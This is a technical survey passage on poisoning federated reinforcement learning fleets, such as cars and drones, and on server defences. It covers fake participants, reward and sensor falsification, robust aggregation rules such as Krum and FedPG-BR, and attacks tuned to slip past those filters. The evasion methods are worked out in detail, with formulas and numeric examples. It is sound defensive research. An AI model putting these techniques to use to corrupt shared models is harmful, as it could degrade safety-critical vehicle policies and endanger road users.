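An attacker can also raise the malicious share of participants by adding fake ones. Cao and Gong make this argument in reply to Shejwalkar and colleagues. One computer can imitate many phones with free software, and the fakes need no data of their own, only the shared model that the server sends them. In one test on shopping records, adding 10 per cent fake participants cut the model's accuracy by 32 per cent, even though the server was given the number of fakes and used trimmed mean, a robust rule that discards the highest and lowest values before averaging.

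Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that working systems already block fake accounts, and they say that a company unable to do so should fix that before it adopts federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that assumption for well-protected systems such as Gboard and Apple's Siri, but think that services built on other companies' software may let fake accounts in. They also describe an attacker who takes over a few real devices, trains a generative model on the data found there, and uses its output to make a large number of fake accounts more convincing.

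An FRL server has no direct view of the vehicles that send it updates, so a car's size and price don't stop an attacker from faking one. Liang and colleagues' server accepted a simulated car alongside the real ones. An attacker could run simulated cars too, and could use recordings from one stolen vehicle to make their surroundings realistic. The server therefore has to rely on proof of identity to keep them out. If all vehicles shared one key, as the anti-theft devices did, an attacker who extracted it could add any number of fakes. Giving each vehicle its own key and accepting only one update per key in each round would force the attacker to steal a key from a real vehicle for every fake.

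## Poisoning through false experience and simple false updates

An agent can poison the shared policy while following every step of the training cycle if an attacker has falsified the rewards or surroundings it learns from. The agent still drives, records trajectories, computes its update with unmodified software and signs that update with a valid key.

The toy car described earlier earned 3 when it braked harder than average and 1 when it braked more softly, which gave an update of (3 − 1)/2 = +1. Suppose an attacker deducts 4 points whenever the car brakes hard close to another vehicle. The return for harder braking falls to −1, the update becomes (−1 − 1)/2 = −1, and the car learns to brake more softly. The car still calculates the update correctly and the road is the same, but the attacker has changed the reward.

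An attacker who can't change the rewards directly may get the same result by falsifying sensor readings. A car learning to keep its distance calculates its penalty from the gap and closing speed it measures. If its sensors falsely show the gap shrinking just after it brakes, its unaltered reward function will penalise braking.

One such car has little effect on a large fleet. With nine honest cars sending +1, the average is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so the fleet still learns to brake harder, but more slowly. To make the average negative, the attacker has to deduct more than 20 points from a return of 3, or more than 200 in a fleet of 100. If the software limited every return to between −5 and 5, the lowest update the attacker could cause would be −5, and the average in the fleet of ten would be at least 0.4.

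### Choosing the false rewards

Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024), in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of false rewards as an optimisation problem:

choose r̂ to minimise A(θ_T), subject to D(r̂, r) ≤ ε

Here r stands for the true rewards of one compromised agent, r̂ for the false ones, and θ_T for the shared policy after the last round. If the attacker wants to do damage, A is the return the shared policy earns. If they want a particular behaviour, A is the distance between the shared policy and the one they want. D measures the tampering as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ε is the attacker's budget. A budget makes sense both for a malicious member who wants to avoid detection and for an outsider for whom tampering takes resources.

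The attacker sees only the compromised agent's data and model and the shared policy, so it can't foresee what the other agents will learn. Ma and colleagues therefore use a shortcut in which the attacker, at each learning step, shifts the rewards by a total distance of ε in the direction that most reduces the compromised agent's objective.

Many agents also train a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and the server merges the critics too. In that case the attacker trains a private critic on the true rewards, which it uses to find the changes that would do the most harm. It also trains a public critic on the false rewards and sends that one to the server, which therefore receives what unmodified software would have produced from the false rewards.

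Their theorem guarantees some damage under four assumptions:

- each agent takes one learning step per round;
- the server uses a plain average;
- the fleet's objective J changes smoothly with the compromised agent's rewards, with a constant L that limits how sharply its slope can change;
- the attacker tampers only in the latest round, after clean training.

The proof then gives

J(clean) − J(poisoned) ≥ εηB/n − Lε²/2

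where η is the learning rate and n the number of agents. B measures how far the tampering, once it has passed through the agent's update, pushes the shared policy towards lower returns. If B is positive and ε is below 2ηB/(nL), the right-hand side is positive and the attack must do some harm. The largest guaranteed loss is η²B²/(2Ln²), so doubling the fleet cuts it to a quarter. (The published proof has L² in place of L here, apparently a slip.) The theorem says nothing about whether the damage lasts, and B is not positive in every case.

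Ma, Rathi and Etesami's *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is an earlier version of the same work, with the same three authors and the same theorem. The largest fleets in its main experiments are also the same size. The 2023 version allows for several corrupted agents and for tampering with any observation, and its agents take 50 local steps per round. The 2024 version concentrates on tampering with one agent's rewards, reports five local steps, and adds a comparison with an attack designed for a single learner. Later papers such as *When to Intervene?* (2026) cite both versions, but the two should count as one piece of evidence.

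### One attacker against small fleets

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and making jointed figures hop, walk or run. None involved a road vehicle or a drone. Training lasted 200 rounds, and the server took a plain average of the participants' updates.

With a budget of 1, the attacker could change the rewards from a run of up to 300 steps by about as much as the cart earns in one step. One attacker lowered the shared policy's reward in fleets of up to three or four agents, depending on the task, but failed in the cart task with five. When Ma and colleagues kept a quarter of the agents malicious, the attack still worked in the cart task as the fleet grew to 100.

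A single attacker with a budget of 100 could damage a fleet of 100. That budget is a hundred times the cart's reward per step, so a limit on rewards might well have blocked the attack.

The direction of the tampering mattered more than its size. For comparison, Ma and colleagues subtracted a random number between 0 and 1 from every reward. Over 300 steps, this moved the rewards a distance of about 10 from their original values, ten times the attacker's budget, but did much less damage than the attack. With proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method that trains a critic, the fleet learned almost as well as it did without an attack. Lowering all rewards by similar amounts mostly preserves which actions look better.

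They also tried a defence in which the server runs each submitted policy for ten episodes and weights it by the average reward it earns. With two agents, one of them malicious, this largely worked for the cart, the hopper and the walker. It failed for Half Cheetah, the running figure, which they consider closer to real applications. The results in the 2023 version are less favourable, with defended fleets still lagging well behind clean ones during training.

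Ma and colleagues don't explain the failure, but the weighting formula may be partly responsible. It divides each policy's average reward by the sum of all the averages, so negative averages can distort the weights. For example, average rewards of −10 and 12 would give weights of −5 and 6. Driving rewards can be negative too, for instance when a car gets too close to the one in front. The defence also needs a realistic test environment on the server, although Ma and colleagues criticise other defences for giving the server access to the agents' environments.

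### Tasks that resist false rewards

Some tasks are hard to poison even when the learner has no defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which ones for a single learner in a linear Markov decision process, a simplified model in which each reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation and action. The attacker wants the learner to follow a chosen policy in nearly every episode, while the total tampering grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

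Their test checks whether there is a set of false rewards that leaves the rewards for the attacker's chosen actions unchanged and makes those actions better than every alternative, by a positive margin, in every state the chosen policy reaches. If such a set exists, the attacker needs to change rewards less over time, because no changes are needed once the learner behaves as desired. Otherwise, the attacker has to keep changing rewards for as long as training lasts.

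For a car, the result depends on how closely the rewards for hard and soft braking are linked. If both depend on the same features, an attacker can't make hard braking look bad without doing the same to soft braking. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found that their test also predicted which of several more realistic tasks were easy to poison, though their proof doesn't cover those tasks.

Limiting rewards also helps here. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* shows that when rewards are bounded, an attacker who manipulates only rewards has no guarantee of success, but one who also manipulates actions can force any policy. For fleets whose agents all learn in the same environment, *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) proves that malicious agents cause some loss of statistical efficiency that no learning method can avoid.

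### Random actions and random numbers

Cruder attacks need no optimisation. Fang and colleagues tested two from Fan and colleagues, whose filter, FedPG-BR, is meant to withstand them. In the random-action attack, a malicious agent acts at random and computes its update from the result. In the random-noise attack, the agent skips the learning and fills its update with random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1,000.

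The noise is powerful against a plain average but easy to notice. Suppose nine of 30 toy cars send such numbers while the other 21 send +1. The honest cars contribute 0.7 to the average, and the noise typically adds or subtracts about 3. This pushes the shared policy around in no consistent direction, and a typical malicious value of around 32 stands out from +1.

Random actions produce updates that are harder to recognise. The REINFORCE formula assumes that the policy chose the recorded actions. If something else chose them, the update is biased even though the software computed it as designed. With nine of 30 agents acting at random in a pole-balancing task, the reward under trimmed mean fell to 152.7 out of 1,000. Trimming can miss a biased update of ordinary size. A fault can have the same effect as this attack, as Tun and colleagues showed with a robot that moved at random.

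### When agents have different tasks

In *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries*, Anwar and Raychowdhury (2021) studied agents that each learn in a different environment but need one policy that works in all of them. Each agent sends all its parameters to the server, which averages them across agents. One malicious agent sends parameters of its own. These are about as large as an honest agent's unless the malicious agent multiplies them by a factor λ.

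Two common attacks turned out to be weak when the updates they send are of normal size. In one, the attacker sends random parameters. In the other, the attacker trains a policy to earn as little reward as possible, hoping to cancel what the honest agents have learned. This requires that the agents' environments be similar and that a bad policy's parameters be roughly the negatives of a good one's, and usually neither is true. The attacker may also never encounter some situations that other agents face, and so never learn to do badly in them.

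Their adaptive attack uses the average returned by the server instead of manipulating the environment. The attacker compares that average with its own last update to estimate what the other agents sent. It then sends the negative of that estimate, scaled by a factor λ, to erase what the fleet has learned and leave no basis for choosing one action over another. If λ equals the number of honest agents, the parameters cancel almost completely. If λ = 1, each merge keeps a fraction (n − 2)/n of their value in a fleet of n agents, or 10/12 in a fleet of twelve.

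Each round, the fleet loses a sixth of everything it has learned so far. If the honest agents add the same amount in every round, the total levels off at about five rounds' worth of learning, since (10/12)/(2/12) = 5. In a fleet of four, it levels off at one round's worth. The experiments confirmed that faster learning by the honest agents weakens the attack. A server could probably detect the attack by comparing each set of parameters with the policy it last sent out, because the malicious set has a normal size but points in nearly the opposite direction.

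In a test with twelve mazes, the adaptive attack at normal size cut the rate at which honest agents reached the goal by 98 per cent. The other two attacks were about half as effective. Anwar and Raychowdhury then trained four simulated drones, each in a different indoor environment, to steer from camera images without hitting anything. They measured how far the three honest drones flew on average before crashing:

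| What the fourth drone sent | Ordinary training | Modified training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest parameters | 1,137 m | 1,156 m |
| Random parameters | 1,098 m | 1,134 m |
| Parameters of a deliberately bad policy | 1,076 m | 1,028 m |
| Adaptive attack | 6 m | 1,042 m |

They don't report how much the results varied between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The fall to 6 metres is far too large to be explained by chance.

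In the modified training, each drone first learns alone for 1,000 of the 4,000 episodes. The server periodically sends each policy to another randomly chosen agent, which tries it out and reports the reward. Agents whose policies score badly on average must wait longer between contributions, and the wait doubles each time they fail again. The server never excludes an agent entirely, so an honest agent can recover from a wrong judgement, as one did in one of the maze tests.

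The tests include only one malicious agent that lies about other agents' policies. Several such agents could recognise each other's policies and rate them highly while rating everyone else's poorly. The method is also risky outside simulation, because an honest drone has to fly with a policy that may be malicious to test it. An honest agent in a very unusual environment could also score badly, and the fleet would then lose the experience it most lacks.

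### Could an attacker control a vehicle's surroundings?

Fang and colleagues exclude attackers who manipulate environments or rewards, calling such scenarios "often impractical" and citing the 2023 version of Ma and colleagues' paper as an example. Ma and colleagues argue that such attacks are practical, because anyone could buy a device that takes part in federated training and feed false signals to its sensors.

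The attacker in Fang and colleagues' paper needs more access than that. By default, the attacker knows every agent's update and writes the malicious ones, which on a car would mean getting into the training software. A car's owner could mislead its sensors without breaking into anything.

But the optimised attack requires more than misleading a sensor. The attacker has to read the car's true rewards and its policy to work out the most harmful rewards, then replace the true rewards with those. This also requires access to the software, and an attacker with that access may be able to write the update directly. Falsifying rewards still makes sense if the manufacturer protects the code that computes and signs updates better than the data that goes into it.

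Outsiders can influence a vehicle's surroundings more easily than those of most learning machines, because they share the road with it. A driver could close in from behind whenever a learning car brakes, or someone could place misleading objects beside a junction. Such attackers would have little control over the resulting rewards, and would have to repeat the trick often enough to outweigh the car's ordinary driving. An object at a busy junction could affect many cars without the attacker compromising any of them, but it would mainly distort what they learn about that kind of junction. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues tested such an attack.

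The objection is weaker for fleets that learn in simulation. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give training on an untrusted simulator as a practical case of reward poisoning. Someone who can edit the simulator's reward function can set every reward exactly, and if all the agents use the same simulator, no honest updates remain to offset the false ones.

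## Filtering policy updates at the server

A server that sees only policy updates can't tell whether false rewards, a broken sensor or an intruder caused a bad one. It can still compare the updates and leave out the outliers. Researchers have proved for several such methods that a fleet will keep learning as long as fewer than half of its agents are Byzantine, meaning that they may send anything, whether because of a fault or an attack.

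### Four ways to merge updates

Suppose n agents send updates g₁ to gₙ, and at most f of the agents are malicious. The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter of the policy separately. For a given parameter, the median is the middle of the n values, or the midpoint of the middle two. The trimmed mean drops f values at each end:

trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / (n − 2f)

In the earlier toy fleet, where nine cars send +1 and one sends −19, both rules give +1.

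Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one whole update. Each update gets a score,

score(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 other updates closest to gᵢ. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

FLTrust, a rule from federated learning on labelled data, compares every update with one that the server has computed from data it trusts. If g₀ is the server's update, agent i gets the trust score

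tᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. The server rescales each update to the length of g₀ and takes a weighted average:

g = Σ tᵢ (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ / Σ tᵢ

FLTrust gives the −19 no weight if the server's own update is positive. It doesn't need an honest majority, but the server needs trustworthy data, which in FRL means trajectories it has run itself. If the server's simulator differs from the roads on which the cars learn, FLTrust may give honest cars' updates too little weight.

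The median and Krum can also discard what honest agents have learned. Suppose three cars each learn something different and send the updates (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The average is (1, 1, 1), but the median is (0, 0, 0), so the shared policy does not change. Krum would keep one car's update and discard the other two.

### How honest differences hide an attack

Suppose the updates of eight honest cars range from 0.2 to 1.6 in steps of 0.2. Their median and average are both 0.9. Two malicious cars then send 0.2, which doesn't stand out because the lowest honest update is also 0.2. The median and the trimmed mean with f = 2 both fall to 0.7, and Krum selects 0.4. The plain average falls only to 0.76, so all three robust rules do worse here than no defence.

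The damage is proportional to the spread of the honest values. If they ran from 0.83 to 0.97 in steps of 0.02, the same trick would move the median only from 0.90 to 0.88.

A small shift like this can do lasting harm late in training. Once the fleet has found the best braking strength, the honest updates average zero. If they are still 0.2 apart and the malicious cars keep copying the lowest one, the median is −0.2. The cars therefore brake more and more softly until the honest updates average +0.2 and cancel the attack. Further training doesn't correct the soft braking. The Normalized attack, covered in the next section, is one of several designed to get past filters.

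Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*, use a general form of this relationship. For many robust rules, the merged update F satisfies

‖F − (average of the honest updates)‖ ≤ λ × (largest distance between two honest updates)

where λ depends on the rule and on the number of malicious agents. For ten agents and a policy with many parameters, their formulas give these values:

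| Rule | λ with no malicious agents | λ with three malicious agents |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 0 | 0.86 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 2.27 |
| Krum (a close variant) | 2 | 2.32 |
| Median | 3.16 | 3.78 |

These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. Krum and the median have a positive λ even in an honest fleet, because one car's update or a set of medians usually differs from the average. Minimum-diameter averaging has the best limit. It examines every group of n − f updates and averages the group whose members lie closest together. With ten agents, three of them malicious, there are 120 groups, but with 100 agents, 30 of them malicious, there are about 3 × 10²⁵, far too many to check.

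A server can therefore limit the damage by using a better rule or by making honest updates more alike. Longer batches of trajectories reduce the differences caused by chance, but not those caused by heterogeneity, meaning differences in the agents' surroundings. Tun and colleagues cite a proof that even without an attack, averaging policies across environments gives a worse result the more the environments differ.

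### FedPG-BR, step by step

FedPG-BR, the method that Fan and colleagues published in 2021, reduces the chance differences between updates and then uses how close together honest updates should be to filter out the others. It relies on a number σ, the furthest that the gradient from any single trajectory can lie from the true gradient. Each round has five steps:

1. The server sends the current policy θ₀ to n agents. Each honest agent runs B trajectories and returns the average gradient.
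2. The server applies a strict filter. It finds the updates that lie within a set distance of more than half of all updates, and averages them. The submitted update nearest to that average becomes the reference, and the server accepts every update within the same distance of it.
3. If the strict filter accepts fewer than (1 − α)n updates, where α is the assumed share of malicious agents, the server starts again with a lenient filter that uses a larger distance.
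4. The server averages the accepted updates. The result is μ.
5. The server improves the policy over several small steps, using μ and some trajectories of its own.

The strict distance is 2σ√(V/B), where V = 2 ln(2n/δ) and δ is the accepted probability that an honest update falls outside it. For ten agents and the largest δ that the proof allows, this distance is about 0.96σ with 100 trajectories per agent and 0.11σ with 10,000. The lenient distance is 2σ. If every agent has the same environment, honest updates can't be further apart than that, so the lenient filter never rejects one. Any malicious update that gets through lies within 3σ of the true gradient.

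The filter can fail when cars' surroundings differ, as the eight honest cars from before show. Their updates lie up to 0.7 from their average, so let σ be 0.7, and let the two malicious cars send −0.6. At a strict distance of 0.67, the server accepts seven honest updates, one fewer than the expected eight. It therefore switches to the lenient distance of 1.4 and accepts all ten. The merged update is 0.6 instead of 0.9, the same as it would be without a filter.

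In the fifth step, the server runs b trajectories with its current policy θ, where b is much smaller than B, and moves the policy in the direction

v = (1/b) Σ [ g(τ | θ) − ω g(τ | θ₀) ] + μ

The fleet measured μ at the old policy θ₀, and the bracket estimates how much the gradient has changed since then. Both terms in the bracket use the same trajectories, so much of their random error cancels. Over a whole round, the server runs about as many trajectories as one agent does.

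The factor ω is an importance weight. The server's trajectories come from the new policy, so they over-represent what the new policy tends to do. To estimate the old policy's gradient from them, the server multiplies each trajectory's contribution by

ω = p(τ | θ₀) / p(τ | θ)

If the old policy was half as likely as the new one to produce a trajectory, that trajectory gets a weight, ω, of one half. These weights can become extreme on long trajectories. If the old policy was 1 per cent more likely to take each action, ω is about 2.7 after 100 steps and about 20 after 300. The proof assumes that the variance of the weights stays below a fixed limit. Ganesh and colleagues criticise this assumption as impossible to verify in practice.

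The server's own trajectories don't undo poisoning, because any malicious content left in μ enters every small step unchanged. Unlike FLTrust, the filter doesn't compare the agents' updates with a gradient from the server.

### What FedPG-BR achieved and what its proof covers

Fan and colleagues tested ten agents, three of them malicious, on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a jointed figure run. The malicious agents sent random numbers, acted at random, or reversed their true gradient and multiplied it by 2.5. On the running task, two methods without a filter did worse with these ten agents than a single agent did alone, and neither could learn at all when the malicious agents acted at random. FedPG-BR, which filters updates, did about as well as it did with ten honest agents.

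Another experiment tested FedPG-BR against three attackers that know how the filter works. They pool their honest gradients to estimate the true one, then all send that estimate shifted by about as much as the filter should tolerate. This made FedPG-BR perform only slightly worse. But the attackers always shift the estimate in the same way and never search for the direction that would hurt the policy most, so the test doesn't show how well the filter would withstand an optimised attack.

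The proof concerns how many trajectories each agent needs before the expected squared length of the gradient falls to ε. For a single agent, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε^(5/3), compared with 1/ε² for REINFORCE. For n agents with a malicious share α below one half, it is of the order

1/(ε^(5/3) n^(2/3)) + α^(4/3)/ε^(5/3)

The first term, which reflects the saving described earlier, shrinks as the fleet grows, but the second doesn't. Ignoring constants, three malicious agents in a fleet of ten raise the data each agent needs from 0.22 to 0.42 times what a lone agent needs. If 30 per cent of agents are malicious, this figure stays above 0.20 however large the fleet is, so by this bound federation saves at most four-fifths of the data.

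The error bound also has large constants. With ten agents, 30 per cent of them malicious, and 100 trajectories per batch, malicious agents contribute about 4σ² to the bound. Only larger batches reduce this contribution, and bringing it down to 0.01σ² would take about 64,000 trajectories per agent in every round. The bound assumes the worst case, and nothing in the experiments suggests that so many trajectories would be needed in practice, but it gives little assurance for batches of ordinary size.

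The proof also omits much that a vehicle manufacturer would need to know. It guarantees only that training reaches a stationary point, a policy at which the gradient of expected reward is close to zero. A policy that keeps a car standing still can be a stationary point, since small changes to it leave the car still and the reward the same. A stationary point with a high average return can still be a policy that causes rare crashes. The guarantee also covers a policy drawn at random from all the rounds of training, whereas a manufacturer would probably release the last one or the best one.

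The method needs a trusted server that can run the task itself, and agents that all learn in separate copies of one environment. Vehicles in a fleet spread over motorways, villages and icy passes do not share one environment. Fan and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation, and also note that their filter works only with learning methods that reduce the variance of updates.

### Proofs that reach the best policy

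Ganesh and colleagues prove global convergence, a stronger result that limits how far the learned policy's expected return falls short of the best possible. Their server runs no trajectories. Each agent reduces the noise in its update by combining new gradients with those from all earlier rounds, after correcting the old ones for how the policy has changed since. Honest updates grow more alike as training goes on, which makes it harder for a malicious agent to pass off its update as normal variation. The server merges the updates with a robust rule, uses only the direction of the result, and sets the step length itself, so a huge update can't change the policy drastically.

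After T rounds, the shortfall in return is at most

√e/(1 − γ) + a term of order √(log T/(nT)) + a term of order λ√((log n + log T)/T)

The last two terms, including the one due to malicious agents, vanish with more training, but the first remains. In it, e measures how well the chosen type of policy can represent good behaviour. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, an e of 0.0001 allows a shortfall of 1, which is 1 per cent of the highest possible return if no reward exceeds 1.

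The result requires every small change in the parameters to change the policy's behaviour noticeably. Many common neural networks don't meet this condition, because doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out often leaves the output unchanged. For such networks, the proof applies to an idealised version of the problem.

Under the best rules, the data each agent needs is roughly proportional to 1/n + f²/n², where n is the number of agents and f is the number that are malicious. With 100 agents, this expression equals 0.01 if all are honest, 0.02 if ten are malicious and 0.10 if 30 are. Ganesh and colleagues argue that no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. They count trimmed mean among the best rules, but its bound contains an extra factor that can reach 4(n − f) for a policy with thousands of parameters. With ten malicious agents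 out of 100, that factor is 360, which eliminates the guaranteed benefit of learning jointly. Minimum-diameter averaging has no such factor, but it is impractical for a fleet of that size.

In these tests, again with three malicious agents out of ten, training with each of the six robust rules produced a policy that balanced a pole on a cart perfectly within 1,000 trajectories. On a second balancing task, only minimum-diameter averaging reached the top score under every attack. Random actions were again harder to filter than altered gradients. Tests on the more demanding walking and running tasks used only random noise, one of the easiest attacks to detect.

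### Robust Q-learning

Another line of work replaces the policy network with a table. For each situation s and action a, the table holds Q(s, a), the return expected from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, September 2026) presents a method in which each agent collects many samples for every entry before reporting to the server. For each sample, the agent computes the immediate reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next situation, then sends the server the average for each entry. Averaging brings honest reports close together, as longer batches do in FedPG-BR.

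The server then uses the median of means. It divides the agents into groups, averages each entry within every group, and takes the median of the group averages. If T is the number of samples per entry that each agent collects, the error in the table is roughly of the order

1/√(nT) + √α/√T

Both terms vanish as T grows, so given enough data the fleet finds the correct values despite the malicious agents. The number of messages grows only with the logarithm of n and T.

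Maity and Mitra's method can in principle tolerate any share of malicious agents below one half, but the way they choose the number of groups requires a share below 1/16 (6.25 per cent). They tested the method on a small simulated grid with ten situations and five actions, for which the theorem also requires about 1,300 agents, even if none is malicious. The simulation used at most 1,000 agents, of which 10 per cent were malicious. The method worked well, but the theorem doesn't cover these conditions.

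Their October follow-up, *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, uses a form of trimmed mean to reduce the second term from √α to roughly α. If 1 per cent of agents are malicious, the term falls from 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is close to the loss that the paper proves is unavoidable.

In a simulated fleet of 2,000, two malicious agents sending extreme values were enough to make plain averaging useless. The robust version's error stayed around 0.01 even with 20 malicious agents. On four standard test problems, including a taxi game and blackjack, 4,800 agents, 1 per cent of them malicious, were more accurate than 1,600 honest ones. These fleets are far larger than most drone groups, and Fan and colleagues tested a much higher malicious share of 30 per cent.

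The follow-up also covers agents that each see only part of the environment. For each entry in the table, the server merges reports only from agents that can observe that situation, and a majority of those agents must be honest. This condition is much stricter than requiring an honest majority in the fleet. If only three cars in a fleet of 1,000 ever drive on ice, an attacker who controls two of them (0.2 per cent of the fleet) can decide what every car learns about ice.

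The basic proof doesn't cover driving data, because successive moments on a road are similar. An extended proof does, but only if each agent discards most of its data so that the remaining samples are nearly independent. In one test, this meant keeping one observation in 140, or 60 of each agent's 8,400, and the error rose from 0.02 with all the data to about 5. Discarding less data than the proof requires gives far better results, but the guarantee no longer applies.

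Neither paper's method is ready for driving, because a table can't hold realistic observations. If each of the eight numbers in Zhang and colleagues' highway simulation were divided into ten levels, the table would have to cover 100 million situations, before counting actions. Maity and Mitra leave neural networks, and agents whose environments behave differently, to future work.

### A threshold that adapts

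Fan and colleagues' filter uses a fixed σ, but the differences between honest updates can change during training. In March 2026, Yang and colleagues addressed this in their system for competing drone companies, whose policies allocate resources and don't control flight. Their method, DAPCR-FedPG, keeps FedPG-BR's two filters but recalculates the allowed distance in every round:

σ = (mean distance between updates) + w × (standard deviation of those distances)

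where w is an adjustable weight.

In the main test, two of five companies added strong noise to their updates. The adaptive filter consistently accepted exactly three companies, while a filter with a fixed threshold sometimes accepted three and sometimes all five. Without any filter, training failed completely. Results were similar with zero or one malicious company, and with two out of six or seven.

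This approach is weak because malicious updates help to set the threshold. Suppose the three honest updates are 1 apart from one another and each malicious update is 10 away from all the others. If w is zero, σ is 7.3; a positive w would change the exact figures here and below. With batches of about 125 trajectories and δ = 0.01, the strict distance is about 4.9, so the server accepts the honest updates and rejects the others. If the malicious updates are only 1.5 away, σ falls to 1.35 and the strict distance to 0.9. No update is then close enough to a majority, so the server uses the lenient distance of 2.7 and accepts every update. The filter works against large noise, the only attack that Yang and colleagues tried, but an attacker who sends less extreme updates could evade it.

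### Privacy against inspection

All of these filters require the server to look at individual updates. This conflicts with one of the main reasons for federating, because an update can reveal something about the recordings behind it. *CQSA* (2026) describes the usual remedy, secure aggregation, in which the server learns only the sum of the updates, and notes that this limits the server's ability to detect Byzantine agents.

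A simple version uses masks. Two cars agree on a secret random number, say 57. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so each message looks meaningless, but the masks cancel in the sum. If all ten cars in the toy fleet do this in pairs, the server can compute the sum of their updates, −10. It can't see that nine cars sent +1 and one sent −19, so it can't compute the median.

One way round this is to hide updates only within groups, so that the server can see each group's total and apply a robust rule to the totals. *DSFL* (2025) combines secure aggregation in groups with a second server. But one malicious car can corrupt its group's total. If 30 cars form ten groups of three, three malicious cars in different groups, 10 per cent of the fleet, corrupt 30 per cent of the totals. Six can corrupt a majority. Larger groups protect privacy better, but fewer attackers are then needed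 to corrupt a majority.

Other designs apply the robust rule to disguised updates. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) combines existing robust rules with coded computing, which spreads encoded pieces of the data over several machines. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) addresses participants whose data differ, and *Giskard* (2026) addresses large networks without a central server, which a later section covers. These designs come from general federated learning, where honest updates usually vary less than in FRL.

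Cars could also prove that their hidden updates follow certain rules. ByzSFL, an earlier system that *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) cites, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A car could use one to prove that its update's length is within a set limit, which would rule out the update of −19. The two malicious cars that sent 0.2 would still pass, because their updates are as short as an honest car's.

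## Attacks built to pass the filters, and voting as a reply

The two malicious cars that sent 0.2 passed every filter because an honest car had sent the same value. Researchers have developed this trick into general attacks that estimate how much honest updates differ and stay within that range. Most come from studies of image classifiers, but several also work against FRL.

### Small shifts in many parameters

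Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that an attacker can do without large changes. For each parameter, every malicious participant sends the same value:

malicious value = honest mean + z × honest standard deviation

z is small enough that a few honest participants' values probably lie further out than the malicious value. Together with the attackers, these participants form a majority, so the median lands on or beyond the malicious value. In one published example, 24 of 50 participants are malicious and z is 1.75. For nine malicious participants out of 30, the same calculation gives a z of about 0.73.

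In a policy with thousands of parameters, such an update lies closer to the mean than most honest updates do. An honest update differs from the mean by about one standard deviation in a typical parameter, while the malicious update differs by only 0.73 standard deviations in each. Krum, which selects the update with the closest neighbours, is therefore likely to choose it. Honest deviations vary in direction and mostly cancel out over time, but malicious ones can push the same way in every round.

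Attackers who can't see honest updates can estimate them from their own data. When 20 per cent of participants were malicious, the attack lowered an image classifier's accuracy by 50 per cent.

In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, replaced the fixed shift with a search for the largest one that still looks honest. They proposed two limits:

- MinMax keeps the malicious update's greatest distance from any honest update no larger than the greatest distance between two honest ones.
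- MinSum adds up the squared distances from the malicious update to all honest ones, and keeps this total no larger than the highest total for any honest update.

MinSum is usually the stricter limit, but for the eight honest cars whose updates ranged from 0.2 to 1.6, both limits allow a malicious value as low as 0.2.

Neither attack requires knowledge of the server's aggregation rule. In one image test where the attackers couldn't see honest updates, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacks lowered accuracy by 45.6 points when the attackers knew the rule and 44.5 when they didn't, so keeping the rule secret would have reduced the loss by only 1.1 points. Baruch and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by 30.0 points in the same test. Both attacks also work on driving policies. With FedPG-BR as the filter, Zhang and colleagues measured no-collision rates of about 14 per cent under each.

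Later attacks refine the idea. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argue in *PoisonedFL* that malicious participants lose much of their effect when they coordinate only within a round, so their attack keeps the malicious updates consistent across rounds. Zhao, Shi and colleagues, in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, adapt the malicious update to the boundary of the region that a defence trusts.

### Turning the merged update

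Moving the merged update a long way doesn't always harm the policy. Suppose the honest agents' merged update is (1, 0). An attack that changes it to (3, 0) moves it a distance of 2, but the policy still changes in the same direction, only faster. An attack that changes it to (0, 1) moves it just 1.41, yet the fleet gets none of the improvement the honest agents found.

The Normalized attack, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore aims at direction. It seeks malicious updates that maximise

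‖ u/‖u‖ − u′/‖u′‖ ‖

where u is the merged update without the attack and u′ the merged update with it. Dividing each by its own length leaves only its direction. The result is 0 if the two point the same way, 1.41 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The attacker first looks for a harmful direction, then for a length at which the server's rule lets the most harm through. By default it knows that rule and every agent's update.

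A distance-based filter such as FedPG-BR limits this turning only while honest updates are long. Suppose every honest update is identical and has length 1, nine of 30 agents are malicious, and the filter accepts anything within 0.5 of the honest update. The attackers can move the average by at most 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which turns it by less than 9 degrees. Honest updates become shorter as the policy approaches a stationary point. Once their length falls below 0.15, the same attackers can reverse the average while staying within the accepted range.

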